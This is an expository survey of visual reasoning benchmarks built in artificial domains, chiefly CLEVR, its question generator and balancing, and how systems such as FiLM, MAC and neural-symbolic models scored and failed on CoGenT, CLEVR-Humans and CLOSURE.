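# Visual reasoning benchmarks in artificial domains: CLEVR, ShapeWorld, ARC and what they measure

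## Why reasoning is tested in artificial worlds

Visual reasoning benchmarks test whether a computer system can work something out from a picture, such as how many objects fit a description or what rule turns one pattern into another. Some of the best-known ones use closed domains, also called idealised domains. These are invented worlds of coloured shapes or small grids in which the test maker chooses every object, property and rule. CLEVR poses questions in English about rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. ShapeWorld pairs flat coloured shapes with captions that may be true or false. Several sets of matrix puzzles imitate a classic intelligence test, and ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of grid puzzles that the solver must complete from a few worked examples. CLEVR and ShapeWorld were created because tests built on photographs had proved disappointing.

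### Answering without looking

Visual question answering is the task of answering questions about images. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed an open-ended version and released a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions, which soon became one of the most widely used in the field. A year later, most systems scored between 60% and 70% on it, while people scored 83%.

A system could get much of that score without seeing the picture. Goyal, Khot and colleagues found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. These patterns arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when one was in view.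 A system that Goyal and colleagues trained on the questions alone scored 48.2%, about twelve points below the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which also used the images and scored 60.4%.

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined questions that recur with many different images, such as "How many zebras?" For 56% of these questions, one standard neural network gave the same answer for at least half the images. When given only the first half of each question, the network already gave its final answer in 40% of cases. Its accuracy on the questions where it repeated answers across images was slightly above its average. The researchers note that this behaviour is in a sense correct, since training rewards a network for capturing the statistics of the dataset, and its answers reflected them.

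Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have solved this problem, because "yes" and "no" can each make up half of all answers while "yes" is still the answer to 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock". The answer has to be uncertain given the question, so the quantity to balance is P(A|Q) and not just P(A). Goyal and colleagues therefore showed workers each question with 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the answer would change. A system that cannot see the images must then get at least one of the pair wrong. Systems trained on the old data scored six to seven points lower on the new data. After training on the full balanced set, which is about twice as large, the challenge winner recovered to 59.1% while the question-only system reached 43.0%, so using the image added sixteen points. This reduced the problem but did not remove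 it. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions; few pictures exist, for example, in which the answer to "What color is the banana?" is anything but yellow.

The problem persists in newer systems. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four frontier models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They then trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. It did better on the test questions than the radiologists and every frontier model in the comparison.

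Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two causes of such results in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. The first is knowledge, as when a language model answers "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it has learned about refrigerators. This seems to be the main cause on MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions with pictures, where GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice items correctly without seeing the pictures. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar 51.2%, and 66.7% on a set of questions about diagrams. The second cause is skewed statistics. VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video, builds its questions from templates, and more than half of its counting answers are "2". When Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of that test and scored it on the rest, its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 points. The same procedure produced almost no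 improvement on MMMU.

### What a closed domain offers

A closed domain is meant to reduce both problems. Someone who generates pictures by program can draw a blue cube as easily as a red one, and can discard questions until each answer is about equally common within each type of question. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) did this in *CLEVR*, then checked the result with a partial-input baseline, a system that receives only part of each item to test whether that part gives away the answer. Their baseline received the question without the picture, and it did about as well as random guessing. It scored close to 12.5% on questions about colour, which had eight possible answers, and close to 50% on questions about size, which had two.

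When a system gives a wrong answer about a photograph, it may have failed to recognise the objects, reasoned badly about them, or lacked some piece of common sense, and a researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone. In an artificial world, the program that draws the scene also keeps a complete record of it. Because the researcher knows both what is in the scene and which steps lead to the answer, they can tally errors separately for questions that require counting or for those that require remembering one object while finding another.

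Artificial worlds can also supply more data. In *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), who made ShapeWorld, treat a dataset as a generator that can produce items indefinitely. Goyal and colleagues needed paid workers to find about 480,000 photographs and answer questions about them, whereas the corresponding change to a generated test requires only new settings. A generator also lets the experimenter make the test worlds differ from the training worlds in a chosen respect, which may matter more than the number of items.

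Lastly, a closed domain limits how much world knowledge can help. A model can't use general knowledge to guess the colour of a CLEVR cylinder, as it could to guess the height of a refrigerator. Johnson and colleagues describe the information in each of their images as "complete and exclusive", meaning that the image contains everything needed to answer the question and outside knowledge doesn't improve the chance of getting it right. The prior knowledge that a task assumes is also explicit, which makes comparisons between people and machines easier to interpret, as Mitchell (2021) points out in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

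A generator has whatever regularities its author left in it, as the templates of VSI-Bench show. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), one model scored 100% on a multiple-choice task about volume without seeing an image, because the layout was fixed. Johnson and colleagues warned that a program with hand-written knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on CLEVR and fail on real scenes, and they wanted researchers to use CLEVR alongside other datasets. Kuhnle and Copestake call artificial data a necessary but not sufficient benchmark for genuine language understanding. Whether it is necessary is debatable, since a system might handle photographs well but do poorly on rendered shapes merely because they look unfamiliar.

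### Older closed domains

Psychologists and AI researchers used artificial worlds long before these benchmarks. John Raven devised his Progressive Matrices in the 1930s as an intelligence test without words. In a typical problem, figures in a three-by-three grid change in a regular way along the rows and columns, and the test-taker picks the missing last figure from a set of candidates. Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, described a program for puzzles of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?". Evans chose these puzzles partly because they offer a simple model of reasoning by analogy and partly because people regard them as a test of intelligence. The program worked from hand-made lists of the lines and arcs in the drawings, not from the drawings themselves. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data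 in a Computer Program*, described a program that took orders and answered questions in English about a simulated robot and its toy blocks, the "blocks world". Winograd held that a computer cannot deal sensibly with language unless it understands the subject under discussion, and a programmer can describe a world of toy blocks in full.

Mikhail Bongard's book *Pattern Recognition* (1970) contains a hundred problems, each with six small pictures on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state what separates the two groups, which may be as simple as large versus small or much more abstract. Douglas Hofstadter's puzzles use strings of letters instead. If abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? One good answer treats each pair of letters as a single unit and gives ppqqrrtt. For xyz, there is no letter after z, so the solver has to find another way of seeing the change. These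 puzzles require abstraction, which means extending a concept to situations that differ on the surface from those in which one learned it. But a hundred problems, or the sixty in a standard Raven test, are far too few to train a neural network, which is one reason many newer sets are generated by programs.

### Training, testing and shortcuts

A neural network learns from a collection of examples, its training set, and researchers then score it on a test set of examples that it has not met. For a model *f*, a test set *D* of inputs *x* with right answers *y*, and a measure ℓ of how wrong each answer is, the measured error is the average

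$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f(x), y).$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions under which a model's error on a test is a fair estimate of its error on new items. The test items must have played no part in making the model, they must be drawn independently from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them. A generated test can easily meet these conditions, but it justifies confidence only about more items of the same kind.

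A test set drawn from the same source as the training set gives no protection against a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that lets a system answer correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Agrawal and colleagues found an example in the VQA dataset in their study of system behaviour. The question "What covers the ground?" appears there only with pictures of snow, presumably because people don't think to ask it about grass. A system that has linked those words to "snow" will be right about every such picture in both the training and test sets, since the same human habit produced both, but it will fail when asked the question about a picture of a lawn.

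Lawns paired with that question would make a useful held-out set, meaning items or combinations of properties that the experimenter deliberately keeps out of training. In the same study, a combination was left out by accident, and a network trained on orange safety cones and green objects of other kinds failed on a picture of green cones. Handling new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation, and in a closed domain the experimenter can choose exactly which combinations to hold out.

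Shortcuts are one threat to construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The concept comes from psychological testing, where researchers applied it to traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. AI researchers have been slow to adopt it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

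### Four claims a score might support

Whether a test is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Imagine a test in which a system sees circles and squares and must say whether there are more circles. It gets 98% right. At least four conclusions are on offer, each stronger than the one before:

1. The system gets these items right, and would do about as well on others from the same generator.
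2. It does so by the intended rule, the rule that the test maker had in mind. It compares the two numbers and does not, for example, compare the total area that each shape covers.
3. It has the concept in other forms. It can also tell which is more when the objects are stars or letters, or when they stand in two rows of different spacing.
4. It has an ability that works outside the domain, on photographs of supermarket shelves, say, or in a written report.

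The score is direct evidence about whether a model gets items right, but even that evidence calls for some caution. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, by following the original collection method as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, although their ranking stayed the same.

To find out whether the system compares numbers or areas, one needs items on which the two rules give different answers, such as three large squares next to five tiny circles. If the generator never produces such pictures, adding more items won't settle the question. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this problem to philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word that applies to things examined before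 some date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, if comparing numbers and comparing areas give the same answer on every test item, the results can't show which rule the system uses, even though the rules would give different answers on other pictures.

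Claims about other forms of the concept, or about abilities outside the domain, need tests of those forms and abilities. Reynolds adds that evidence for each step in an argument does not always add up to evidence for the whole. Suppose one study shows that a model counts circles by the intended rule, and another shows that a stock-taking product built on that model accurately reports the stock on shelves. Both studies may be sound, but if the product uses other software to count, the first study adds no support to the second.

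Low scores can also mislead. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a particular structured format, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. A system might fail the circle test because it formatted its answer incorrectly, even if it had correctly identified which shape there was more of.

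## How CLEVR generates scenes, questions and answers

CLEVR stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning. The name also refers to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Johnson and colleagues wanted to distinguish reasoning from tricks of that sort, so they wrote a program that creates a scene, renders it as an image, generates English questions about it and computes the answers.

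### The scene

Every object in CLEVR has a shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), a size (small or large), a material (shiny "metal" or matte "rubber") and one of eight colours, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. A scene contains between three and ten objects. An object can be left of, right of, in front of or behind another, and two objects can share an attribute, such as size.

The spatial words needed a definition, because what people mean by "behind" depends on context as well as position. Johnson and colleagues settled on a simple rule. Take the direction in which the camera points, flatten it onto the ground, and call the result *b*. If *p*ᵢ is the position of object *i* on the ground, then object *i* is behind object *j* when

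$$b \cdot p_i > b \cdot p_j,$$

and the other three relations work in the same way. The rule leaves no room for doubt, but it isn't quite English. An object at the far left of the picture counts as "behind" one at the far right if it is slightly further back, and few people would describe it that way.

The generator chooses objects at random and places them one at a time. *CLEVR Image Generation*, the guide to the code, explains that each new object must keep a minimum distance from the others, with a minimum gap both from left to right and from front to back, so that no two objects are almost level. If an object doesn't fit after a set number of tries, the generator clears the scene and starts again. It then draws a rough version with each object in its own flat colour and checks that at least 100 pixels of each object are visible. The 3D graphics program Blender renders the final picture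 at 320 by 240 pixels, with small random shifts in the camera and lights.

The generator records each scene as a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and positions, and which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind which others. A researcher could give a system this graph instead of the image to test its reasoning with no risk of visual errors. Johnson and colleagues call this "perfect sight".

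### The question as a program

Each English question has an underlying functional program, a series of small operations that each work on the output of earlier ones. CLEVR has 26 operations. Some filter a set of objects by colour or another attribute, some find the objects in a given relation to another object, and others count a set, look up an attribute or compare two values. The *unique* operation takes a set that should contain exactly one object and returns that object.

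An example scene has five objects. From left to right, they are a small red metal cube, a large yellow rubber sphere, a small blue metal cylinder, a large green rubber cube and a small purple metal sphere. The question is "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?"

| Step | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | all five objects |
| 2 | filter colour: yellow | {yellow sphere} |
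| 3 | filter shape: sphere | {yellow sphere} |
| 4 | unique | yellow sphere |
| 5 | relate: right | {blue cylinder, green cube, purple sphere} |
| 6 | filter shape: cube | {green cube} |
| 7 | unique | green cube |
| 8 | query colour | green |

This program is a chain, but others branch. To count the cylinders that are both in front of one object and to the left of another, the program finds each set separately and then takes the objects common to both. The last operation determines the type of question, so the example is a colour query. The question types together have only 28 possible answers: yes, no, the numbers from 0 to 10, and the fifteen names of sizes, colours, shapes and materials.

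To turn programs into English, Johnson and colleagues defined 90 question families. Each family has one program with blanks and an average of four phrasings. The researchers wrote one or two phrasings for each family and asked online workers to reword them. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the guide to the question code, describes a family of questions about the size of an object that stands in some relation to another. The family's six phrasings include "How big is the ..." and "There is a ...; what is its size?" The generator fills the blanks, randomly swaps in synonyms ("ball" for "sphere", "shiny" for "metal") and leaves out optional words such as "that is" half the time.

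CLEVR's answers come from running a program on a scene graph, so anyone who changes the scene can get the new answer automatically by rerunning the program. Researchers still use CLEVR for this reason. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) edits CLEVR scene graphs and reruns the question programs to make training data for vision-language models, and *CVT-Bench* (2026) uses the rendering code for questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint.

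### Which questions the generator throws away

Filling the blanks at random would produce mostly bad questions. Some would be ill-posed, meaning that a phrase such as "the cube" doesn't refer to exactly one object. In the example scene, "What color is the metal thing to the right of the yellow sphere?" is ill-posed because both the blue cylinder and the purple sphere fit. The *unique* operation detects this error because it fails when it receives two objects.

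A degenerate question has a right answer but contains a step that isn't needed to find it. One example is "What color is the cylinder to the right of the yellow sphere?" The scene has only one cylinder, so a system can answer "blue" without looking for the sphere, even though the question looks as hard as the one about the cube. The generator can detect this by checking whether the relation narrows the set of cylinders. Here it doesn't, because every cylinder in the scene is to the right of the sphere.

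The generator fills in a question one step at a time and runs the unfinished program on the scene after each step. If the scene has no sphere, the generator drops every question that begins by finding one. Generating complete questions and then discarding the bad ones would take far too long. The size family above describes only two objects and one relation, but it allows about 140,000 combinations. The largest families have 19 blanks, enough for four objects and three relations, and allow hundreds of billions.

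Other rules prevent a question from containing its own answer. Without them, the size family could produce "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" In questions that compare two counts, the two descriptions must pick out different sets of objects, which rules out "Are there as many spheres as balls?"

The filter for degenerate questions may be incomplete. In what looks like a working version of the question script, posted under the user name jcjohnson, about a tenth of the relations that the search considers make no difference, and the final check for degeneracy covers only some families. If the released version works the same way, CLEVR contains some degenerate questions. A strict ban, however, would guarantee that whenever a question mentions "the cube to the right of the sphere", the scene has at least two cubes, and a system could learn that from the wording alone.

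### Balancing the answers

To keep answers from becoming lopsided, the generator counts how often each answer has come up within a question family and rejects a new question if its answer is already too common. In the posted script, an answer is too common when its count is more than 1.1 times the second-highest count in the family. For example, if a yes/no family has 111 questions answered "yes" and 100 answered "no", the generator discards the next question whose answer is "yes". A second limit, based on the median count, applies to families with more possible answers. The counts reset every 250 images.

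This balances answers within a family, but not for each wording. Questions in the same family can have descriptions of different lengths, and a scene is less likely to contain a "large red metal cube" than a "red cube". A system given only the question can therefore do better than chance by answering "no" when the description is longer. Counting questions are harder to balance. Scenes have at most ten objects, and few descriptions fit eight or nine of them, so Johnson and colleagues pushed the answers towards an even spread but did not enforce one.

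The dataset has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, of which 853,554 are distinct. The training set contains 70,000 images and 699,989 questions. The validation set, used to adjust systems during development, and the test set each contain 15,000 images and about 150,000 questions. Roughly 12% of the distinct questions in the test set also appear in the training set, but with different images. Johnson and colleagues released the answers, scene graphs and programs only for the training and validation sets.

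### How the systems of 2017 did

Johnson and colleagues tested six methods on CLEVR. The simplest always gave the most common answer for the type of question, and another used only the question, without the picture. Three methods combined the question with a summary of the whole picture and did about equally well. The sixth used attention, which lets a network give some regions of the picture more weight than others. For comparison, online workers answered 5,500 of the test questions, with three workers voting on each answer.

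The table gives the percentage of right answers for four of the methods and for people. The last row shows the range over size, colour, material and shape from a re-run of the same methods in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017).

| Question | Most common answer | Question only | Question and picture | With attention | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
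| All questions | 41.8 | 46.8 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 92.6 |
| Is there any ...? | 50 | 61 | 65 | 71 | 97 |
| How many ...? | 35 | 42 | 44 | 52 | 87 |
| Equal numbers? | 51 | 63 | 57 | 60 | 79 |
| Fewer? | 52 | 73 | 72 | 82 | 87 |
| More? | 50 | 71 | 69 | 74 | 91 |
| What size? | 50 | 50 | 59 | 87 | 97 |
| What colour? | 12 | 13 | 32 | 81 | 95 |
| What material? | 49 | 51 | 58 | 88 | 94 |
| What shape? | 33 | 33 | 48 | 85 | 94 |
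| Same size, colour, etc.? | 50–53 | 50–53 | 53–57 | 50–56 | 94–98 |

CLEVR's balancing held the question-only system to chance on single attributes such as colour, but it did not work for every type of question. That system scored 73% on questions about which set has fewer members, where chance is about 50%, probably because a longer description tends to fit fewer objects. On "equal numbers" questions, no system that saw the picture did better than the question-only system. An average over all questions would have hidden both results. The question-only system's overall score is close to the one that Goyal and colleagues found on photographs, even though the wording of CLEVR's colour questions reveals almost nothing about the answers.

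Attention accounts for most of the improvement over the question-only score, and nearly all of that improvement is on questions about a single object. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the attention system received features for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the picture, while the other methods received one average for the whole picture, which discards most of the information about where things are. Some of the gain may come from the grid rather than from attention.

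### Memory

The attention system could usually identify an object's size, but it did little better than chance at judging whether two objects were the same size. Johnson and colleagues attributed this to a failure of short-term memory, since the comparison requires storing one object's size while finding the other's. They suggested that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once.

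Two other comparisons fit this explanation. On attribute questions, the system scored 93% when the object was identified by its position relative to another, such as the cube to the right of the sphere, but 78% when it was identified by a shared attribute, such as the cube of the same size as the sphere. On questions with two spatial relations, the system scored 92% when the relations formed a chain and 74% when they were on separate branches and the system had to combine two results.

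However, the re-run weakens the claim about attention. Accuracy on the same-attribute comparisons rose from about 50% to about 70% when the researchers kept the attention mechanism but replaced the simple final layer with a slightly larger one. So the mechanism could pass on at least some information about both objects, and part of the problem was how the network then used it. CLEVR's scores for each question type correctly located the weakness but could not identify its cause.

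### Question length and wrong rules

Johnson and colleagues measured the size of a question by the number of operations in its program. They were surprised to find no clear relation between size and accuracy on attribute questions, since questions with longer programs ought to be harder.

The explanation was that many long questions can be answered without all their steps. In the five-object scene, the red cube is at the far left, so the green cube is the only cube to the right of another object. A system that ignores the yellow sphere and looks for a cube to the right of some object will still answer "green", using five operations instead of eight. Johnson and colleagues used the term "effective question" for the shortest version that still gives the right answer. They found it by cutting operations from the start of each program and checking whether the answer changed. Every system did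 worse on questions with a larger effective size.

An effective question differs from a degenerate one. The example question is not degenerate, because without the words "to the right of the yellow sphere" a reader could not know which cube it means. A system can skip the sphere only because of where the objects happen to be. If the purple sphere were at the far left, two cubes would be to the right of something, and the program would need all eight operations.

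Even then, a system could find the green cube by taking whichever cube is in the right half of the picture. To see how often this would work, Johnson and colleagues redefined the spatial operations so that "right" returned everything in the right half of the image, whatever object the question mentioned. They then ran the programs again. On the questions whose answers changed, the attention system did markedly worse at naming attributes. No system beat the question-only one at counting, and none beat always giving the most common answer on whether an object exists. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the systems had not learned what the spatial words mean and were relying on absolute position.

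The drop on attribute questions does not by itself prove that the system was using halves of the picture, because the remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons, such as the relevant objects standing closer together. The results for counting and existence are stronger evidence, since a system that had learned the relations should have done better than guessing. In other cases too, a computer can search CLEVR's million questions for ones that distinguish two rules, as the large squares and tiny circles did earlier, but someone must first think of the wrong rule and write it as a program.

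Johnson and colleagues called CLEVR a diagnostic dataset and wrote that accuracy on it is "not an end goal in itself". They hoped other researchers would use its breakdowns of results to decide what to build next, and suggested two promising directions: systems with an explicit memory and systems that assemble a different network for each question. They retrained the systems on a version of CLEVR in which cubes came in four of the eight colours and cylinders in the other four, then tested them with the colours swapped. The attention system's accuracy on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%.

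## How models solved CLEVR and where the solutions failed

The best system in the original CLEVR study, which used attention, answered 68.5% of the questions correctly at the end of 2016. Another system reached 99.8% in October 2018. Five designs account for most of the rise, and they differ mainly in how much of the reasoning their designers built in. When researchers changed the colours of the objects or the wording of the questions, the accuracy of these systems often fell by twenty percentage points or more.

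### Learning from answers alone

Part of the early gap came from training rather than design. In *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017), Santoro, Raposo and colleagues retrained the attention system with better settings and raised its score to 76.6%. Their own relation network scored 95.5%.

It starts with a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual kind of network for images, which slides small filters over the picture. The output is a grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes one region. The relation network treats every cell as an "object" *o*, although a cell may contain only background or half a cube. A small network *g* takes two cells and the question *q*, and a second network *f* turns the sum over all pairs into an answer:

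$$a = f\Big(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q)\Big).$$

Because the same *g* handles every pair of regions, whatever it learns about one pair applies to all the others. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the grid. An 8 by 8 grid has 4,096 pairs, and a grid twice as wide and twice as high has sixteen times as many.

This design suits questions that require looking at two objects. On comparisons of size, colour, material or shape, the relation network scored 97.1%, while the original attention system did little better than guessing. However, *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that a CLEVR object carries less than seven bits of relevant information (there are 96 kinds of object, and log₂ 96 is about 6.6). With only eight colours, a network could learn "both red", "both blue" and so on separately, without acquiring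 a general notion of sameness.

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, does without explicit pairs. Each layer of a CNN produces a set of feature maps, and each map records how strongly some visual pattern appears at each place in the picture. In the system that Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, describe, a separate network reads the question and outputs two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map *F*:

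$$\text{FiLM}(F_c) = \gamma_c F_c + \beta_c.$$

A γ of zero switches a map off, a large γ amplifies it and a negative γ reverses it. A question about a yellow sphere might, for example, amplify a map that responds to yellow. The system, which repeats this in four successive blocks of layers, scored 97.7%. Its accuracy depended mostly on the scaling. When Perez and colleagues replaced every γ with its average over the training questions, accuracy fell by 65.4 points, while the same change to β lowered it by only one point.

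Perez and colleagues also removed the filters that pass information between neighbouring positions and the maps that mark where each position is, and the system still scored 95.3%. They conclude that each cell of the image features already contains enough spatial information. Another possibility is that many CLEVR questions don't require much spatial comparison, as the earlier test with halves of the picture suggested.

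*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC (memory, attention and composition), a network that answers a question in steps using a chain of twelve copies of one unit. Each unit has three parts. The control part puts weights on the words of the question, the read part uses those weights to put weights on regions of the picture, and the write part adds the resulting information to a memory. For "What color is the cube to the right of the yellow sphere?", an early step might put most of its weight on the sphere and a later one on the cube beside it. The question affects the memory only by guiding which regions get weight and how much of the old memory the unit keeps.

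MAC scored 98.9% on CLEVR, and most of its errors were counts that were off by one or mistakes about objects mostly hidden behind others. It also needed less data than the other leading systems that Hudson and Manning tried. When trained on a tenth of CLEVR, MAC scored 85.5%, while the others scored between 49% and 55%.

### Turning the question into a program

Johnson and colleagues, who made CLEVR, took a different approach in their second paper. They trained one network, the program generator, to translate a question into a program, which is a list of operations like the eight in the earlier example. Each operation has its own small neural network, called a module, and the system connects the modules in the order that the program gives. The modules start with much the same structure, and the one for "filter colour: yellow" learns that function only by training on questions whose programs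 include it.

This system scored 96.9% with all 700,000 training programs, 95.4% with 18,000, and 88.6% with 9,000. With the two smaller sets, the generator learned first from the example programs and then by trial and error, rewarded when the final answer was right. CLEVR contains about 450,000 distinct programs, so a system trained on 18,000 must be recombining parts of them to some extent.

After training only on short questions, the system did not recombine what it had learned into longer programs. It scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones, below the attention system's 64.3%. The generator had learned to write short programs, which included the right objects but left out steps.

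Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, replaced the learned modules with ordinary code. One set of networks converts the picture into a table listing each object's shape, size, colour, material and position. Another network converts the question into a program, which hand-written Python code runs on the table. Training used 4,000 labelled images and 270 example programs, three for each question family, followed by trial and error on the questions and answers. The system reached 99.8% accuracy with this training, and 74.4% with only one example program per family.

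| System | All questions | Counting | Comparing attributes | Example programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, as first tested | 68.5 | 52.2 | 52.3 | none |
| Attention, retrained | 76.6 | 64.4 | 75.4 | none |
| Relation network | 95.5 | 90.1 | 97.1 | none |
| Predicted programs with modules | 96.9 | 92.7 | 98.9 | 700,000 |
| FiLM | 97.7 | 94.3 | 99.1 | none |
| MAC | 98.9 | 97.1 | 99.5 | none |
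| Neural-symbolic | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 270 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 96.0 | – |

The result that Santoro and colleagues called "super-human" means less than it seems to, because the comparison was with online workers who had not practised on 700,000 questions or been trained in CLEVR's definition of "behind". The workers scored lowest on counting, where a tired person easily makes mistakes.

Yi and colleagues wrote the meaning of "count" and "right of" into their program, so Johnson and colleagues' caution about hand-written knowledge applies to the neural-symbolic score. Because the reasoning was correct from the start, the 99.8% measures how well the networks recognise objects and translate questions. An advantage of this design is that anyone can read the program behind an answer, which matters because wrong programs can produce right answers. Yi and colleagues found that the module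 system, given 9,000 examples, recovered the true program for only about half of the questions. A later design, *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019), needs no example programs.

### Swapped colours

CoGenT, the Compositional Generalization Test, is the colour-swapping version of CLEVR. In the training images, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Spheres can be any of the eight colours in both training and test images.

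When the colours changed, the newer systems lost more accuracy than the older attention system. The attention system fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, the module system from 96.6% to 73.7%, FiLM from 98.3% to 75.6%, and the neural-symbolic system, the most accurate of the four on CLEVR, from 99.8% to 63.9%.

Yi and colleagues traced the drop in their model's score to the network that labels objects. It had learned to infer shape from colour, so the rest of the system reasoned correctly about mislabelled objects. After they trained a new shape recogniser on greyscale images, the score under swapped colours rose to 98.4%. The repair worked because a person knew to remove colour, so it does not show that a network would learn on its own that colour is irrelevant to shape.

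It may be unfair to expect a model to handle red cubes when it has seen none in training. Johnson and colleagues remark that such a model has no incentive to learn that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. The training pictures do include red spheres, so "red" can't simply mean "cylinder". But it could still partly mean "not a cube", and the models' failures look much like that.

Perez and colleagues found signs that FiLM had separated colour from shape better than its score suggested. To get the γ and β values for "How many cyan cubes are there?", they added the values for cyan spheres and brown cubes, then subtracted those for brown spheres. This method applied to a third of the questions under swapped colours and raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7%. Ordinary further training on 30,000 questions with the swapped colours raised FiLM's accuracy to 96.9%, but its accuracy on the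 original colours then fell to 80.8%, so it had largely replaced one set of associations between colour and shape with another.

### Questions from people

For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues asked online workers to look at CLEVR pictures and write questions that a smart robot would find hard. The answers had to be among CLEVR's 28 possible answers, and the researchers dropped any question that at least two of three other workers got wrong. This left about 18,000 questions for training and 7,000 each for validation and testing. Some only reword CLEVR questions, but others need new vocabulary ("the color of grass") or new skills, such as finding the object with a unique shape or imagining the scene with the cubes removed.

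Systems trained only on CLEVR did badly. The module system scored 54.0%, FiLM 56.6% and MAC 57.4%, while a network given no image scored 27.5%. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) raised the three systems' scores to 66.6%, 75.9% and 81.5%. The scores after fine-tuning are the fairer measure of reasoning, because much of the initial failure came from words missing from the training data.

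They also reverse the ranking of the designs. The neural-symbolic system levelled off at about 68%, however many example programs it received, probably because its programs can use only a fixed list of operations. To find the object with a unique shape, for example, a program must go through the shapes and count the objects of each, and CLEVR's language has no operation for that. FiLM and MAC have no such list and can adjust, at least roughly, to a new kind of question. Even so, Hudson and Manning found that many of MAC's errors involved skills missing from CLEVR, such as judging stability, relative distance or uniqueness.

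### Familiar phrases in new places

CLEVR-Humans changes both the words and the skills required, so it is hard to tell which change caused a model to fail. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps both fixed and changes only how the phrases combine. CLEVR uses phrases such as "the same size as the blue cylinder", but never after "or" or in questions that compare two objects. In those places it uses only spatial phrases, such as "left of the blue cylinder". *CLOSURE* puts the same-attribute phrases there, in seven tests of 3,600 questions each.

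For the earlier scene of five objects, one such question is "How many things are spheres or cubes that are the same size as the blue cylinder?" There are two spheres and one small cube, so the answer is three. Someone who understands CLEVR's questions can work this out without learning anything new.

The table shows four of the seven tests, for systems trained on CLEVR alone. In the "correct programs" row, the module system receives the true program, so its program generator is not tested.

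| System | Same-attribute phrase around a spatial one | In a comparison | After "or" | After "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 93.4 | 66.2 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| MAC | 99.0 | 65.3 | 75.2 | 63.7 |
| Modules, predicted programs | 95.6 | 89.2 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| Modules, correct programs | 98.1 | 90.7 | 44.8 | 64.9 |
| Neural-symbolic | 98.3 | 96.1 | 69.5 | 33.3 |

The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so FiLM and MAC did not score far above guessing. On the "or" questions, which ask for a count, FiLM scored about as well as a model would on CLEVR's counting questions if it always gave the most common number.

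The module results are the most surprising because modules are meant to be rearranged. Even when given the correct program, the modules failed on more than half of the "or" questions, apparently because they had learned to work with the modules they were usually connected to. Bahdanau and colleagues made each module pass on a short list of numbers instead of a whole grid, and accuracy with correct programs rose from 44.8% to 91.5%. The neural-symbolic system's code would have run any correct program without error, so that system's failures came from translating the question into a program.

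That system's "or" score also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The runs differed only in chance details, yet some produced a far more general translation than others. Testing on ordinary CLEVR questions would reveal little about which runs these were.

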